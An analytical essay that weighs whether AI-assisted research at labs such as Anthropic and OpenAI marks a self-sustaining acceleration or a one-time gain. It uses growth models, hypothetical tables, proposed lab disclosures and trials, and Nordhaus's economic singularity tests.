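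OpenAI also gives AI much less credit for the company's progress than METR gives it for Anthropic's. A footnote to Pachocki's post, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The two companies may differ, but the answer also depends heavily on who does the attributing, because neither METR nor OpenAI has published a calculation that outsiders could apply to the other company.

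Pachocki expects AI's share to grow. He thinks deep learning may hold simple ideas that researchers have overlooked for years, and that AI could find many of them at once "as soon as 2027", as it did in mathematics. The analogy is plausible, but software can often check a proof with little compute, while a new pretraining idea may need a large and expensive run to test.

### Why a faster pace may not be a self-sustaining loop

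The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real. But testing for a self-sustaining loop requires observing AI research with people and chips held fixed, and nobody has done that.

A one-time gain could produce the same record so far. Suppose AI takes over a laboratory's routine coding and chart-making and doubles the pace of its research, but later models don't increase it further. The table shows how much progress a laboratory would make each year under three hypothetical continuations, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace.

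| Year ending in October | One-time gain | Growth spurt that fades | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2028 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The evidence ends in 2026, and all three columns are the same through that year. Ord notes that a finite record of growth can't show whether growth will explode, because curves that go to infinity and curves that never do can pass through the same points. More years of data can make one continuation more likely, but they can't rule out a later change.

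AI progress has sped up once before. Epoch AI found that it accelerated on three of four measures around the time the first reasoning models arrived. These models were trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and this new method is a more natural explanation for the acceleration than AI doing research. The fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not concentrated their training on such tasks, but the test also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

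The jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had other possible explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI was making Anthropic's researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to account for the new model. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

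The data are also too coarse to detect a loop that is only just strong enough to accelerate growth. If p in the growth equation is 1.05 and efficiency triples in a year, the growth rate rises by less than 6 percent over that year. Even a 36-fold improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate by only about 20 percent. METR's 95 percent range for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to detect changes of this size.

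### What laboratories could publish

Data on research effort would be more useful than another benchmark, because any estimate of the returns to research, r, depends on how fast that effort grew. A 36-fold gain in efficiency in one year would imply an r of about 1.6 if research effort grew tenfold, 1 if it grew 36-fold, and about 0.8 if it grew 100-fold. The same speed-up can therefore come from high returns to research or from a company greatly increasing its research effort. These figures are rough, because the pace changed during the year.

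Cunningham and colleagues name three unknowns as the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The table lists these with some of their more detailed data requests, Ord's proposal that laboratories report the length of each round, and Pachocki's proposal that they report their loss.

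| What a laboratory would publish | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency measured at several scales | How fast algorithms improve, and whether the gains depend on ever larger training runs |
| Spending on each research input, and how fast each grows | Returns to research, and how much of the speed-up is bought with chips |
| Staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers | How much human labour grew at the same time |
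| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How directly better AI becomes more research |
| Length of each round, separately for pretraining and for the later reinforcement learning | Whether rounds are getting shorter, which a singularity requires |
| Pretraining loss on a common test set | Whether several companies sped up at the same time |

A record of where people still had to step in would also help supply the data on tasks that resist automation, which Chan and colleagues noted was missing. If people kept stepping in on the same tasks from one model to the next, those tasks would likely be bottlenecks.

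Common test sets have already proved practical. Microsoft reported that one of its base models scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test code, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring error per byte instead of per token. At first, each company's own trend matters more than comparisons between companies, and a constant tokenizer and test set are enough to show that trend.

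Anthropic objects that details about what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish called redaction a tradeoff and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. The objection is strong for descriptions of methods but weaker for growth rates. A company could index its research compute and efficiency to 100 in January 2025 and publish only the changes since then, which would be enough to estimate r without revealing methods or absolute amounts.

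### Trials that vary researchers and compute

Companies add researchers, agents and chips at the same time, so published records alone can't show what each one contributes. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly assigns its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest supplying AI labour instead of extra people. A still cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

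The size of the change matters, so the next table shows how much total research effort rises when labour rises and compute stays fixed. It uses the earlier formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight. As before, σ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (compute is a bottleneck) | 1.33 | 1.8 |
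| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 (labour replaces compute easily) | 1.47 | 4.6 |

The three cases give similar results when labour doubles. A manager estimating the gain is unlikely to tell 33 percent from 47 percent, and even a careful trial would need many teams to do it. With ten times the labour, the easy-replacement case gives two and a half times as much effort as the bottleneck case. Few companies could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but they could give some teams ten times as many AI agents. The company would have to supply the agents' computing power separately, so that the teams' budget for experiments stays the same.

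The reverse trial would test the laboratory loop more directly. A company could freeze one group's experiment budget for a year while letting it use each new model. If the group kept improving its algorithms faster and faster, better AI alone would be enough to sustain acceleration, at least at that scale. If its pace jumped with the first model and then levelled off, a one-time gain would be the likelier explanation. The group would have to work without ideas or code from other teams, because copying discoveries from better-funded colleagues would make it look more self-sufficient than it was. Such a trial would slow the company's progress, and few companies would volunteer for it while their competitors kept buying chips.

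### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus searched national statistics for signs of a coming acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he revised and published in 2021. He used "singularity" loosely, to mean a point after which rapid improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his model, the outcome depends on whether computers and software can replace other inputs to production, especially human labour. If they can't, the tasks that computers can't do keep growth at ordinary rates, even when computing is cheap. If they can, production shifts increasingly to the inputs that improve fastest. A rising share of national income going to the owners of capital is therefore an early sign of this shift.

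Suppose capital earns 30 percent of income, workers earn the rest, and capital per worker rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25, capital's share rises to about 40 percent. If σ is 0.8, the return on capital falls so quickly that its share drops to about 19 percent. Income statistics can show which case applies well before output grows much faster.

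Nordhaus checked several such signs. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a growing share of income, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that stock. People should also spend a growing share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheaper. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that he put the possible turning point a century or more away.

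His data came from before the present boom, and one of his signs has strengthened since then. Information technology's share of investment has clearly risen, with US spending on data centres at about 2.5 percent of GDP. This sign has become less informative, though, because a building boom raises the share of computers in the capital stock whether or not anybody earns a return on them. Productivity growth, the most important sign, is harder to inflate this way. It hasn't strengthened, and the gains from AI have been small so far.

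The tests are also weak evidence about laboratories. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so algorithms could improve faster every month for some time without raising national productivity. If Nordhaus's signs all turned positive, the economy-wide loops would probably be accelerating, but the laboratory loop might be accelerating even if the signs stayed negative.

### What each explanation predicts

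The competing explanations overlap in the data available now, but they lead to different patterns in laboratories and in the national statistics.

| Explanation | Pattern in laboratory data | Pattern in national data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining laboratory loop | Efficiency grows faster with each new model, even where research compute and staff are flat | Little change at first, then faster growth if the gains spread beyond research |
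| One-time gain from automation | The pace steps up as AI takes over routine work, then holds steady or fades while AI keeps improving | No lasting change in growth |
| More chips and money | The pace rises and falls with research compute and slows soon after chip deliveries do | Investment rises well before productivity, which may not follow |
| Change of measure or focus | One index bends sharply while tests of other abilities keep to their old trend | No change |
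| Economy-wide loops | Laboratories speed up after their revenue and chip supply do | Productivity growth and capital's share of income keep rising together |

A change of measure is the easiest explanation to check, because outsiders can run several unrelated tests on the same models. The checks so far suggest it accounts for at most part of the speed-up. Anthropic's scores rose faster on a broad index, OpenAI's loss fell faster on a very different measure, and METR's interviews also suggested a speed-up.

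Distinguishing a one-time gain from a continuing acceleration mostly takes time. If by October 2027 Anthropic has again made as much progress as used to take two years, even though its models do much more of the research than now, that would suggest that further automation was barely speeding up the work. Three or four years' worth of progress would favour a continuing acceleration, but only if research compute had stayed on its earlier trend.

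The laboratory loop and chip purchases are the hardest pair to separate, because a company whose AI makes research more productive will buy more chips, and more chips make its AI better. If a shortage of chips or power held a laboratory's computing capacity flat for half a year, its progress in those months would be unusually good evidence of how strong the loop is without added chips. The laboratory would have to publish its figures for that period, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether slower progress came from the shortage or from a weakening loop.
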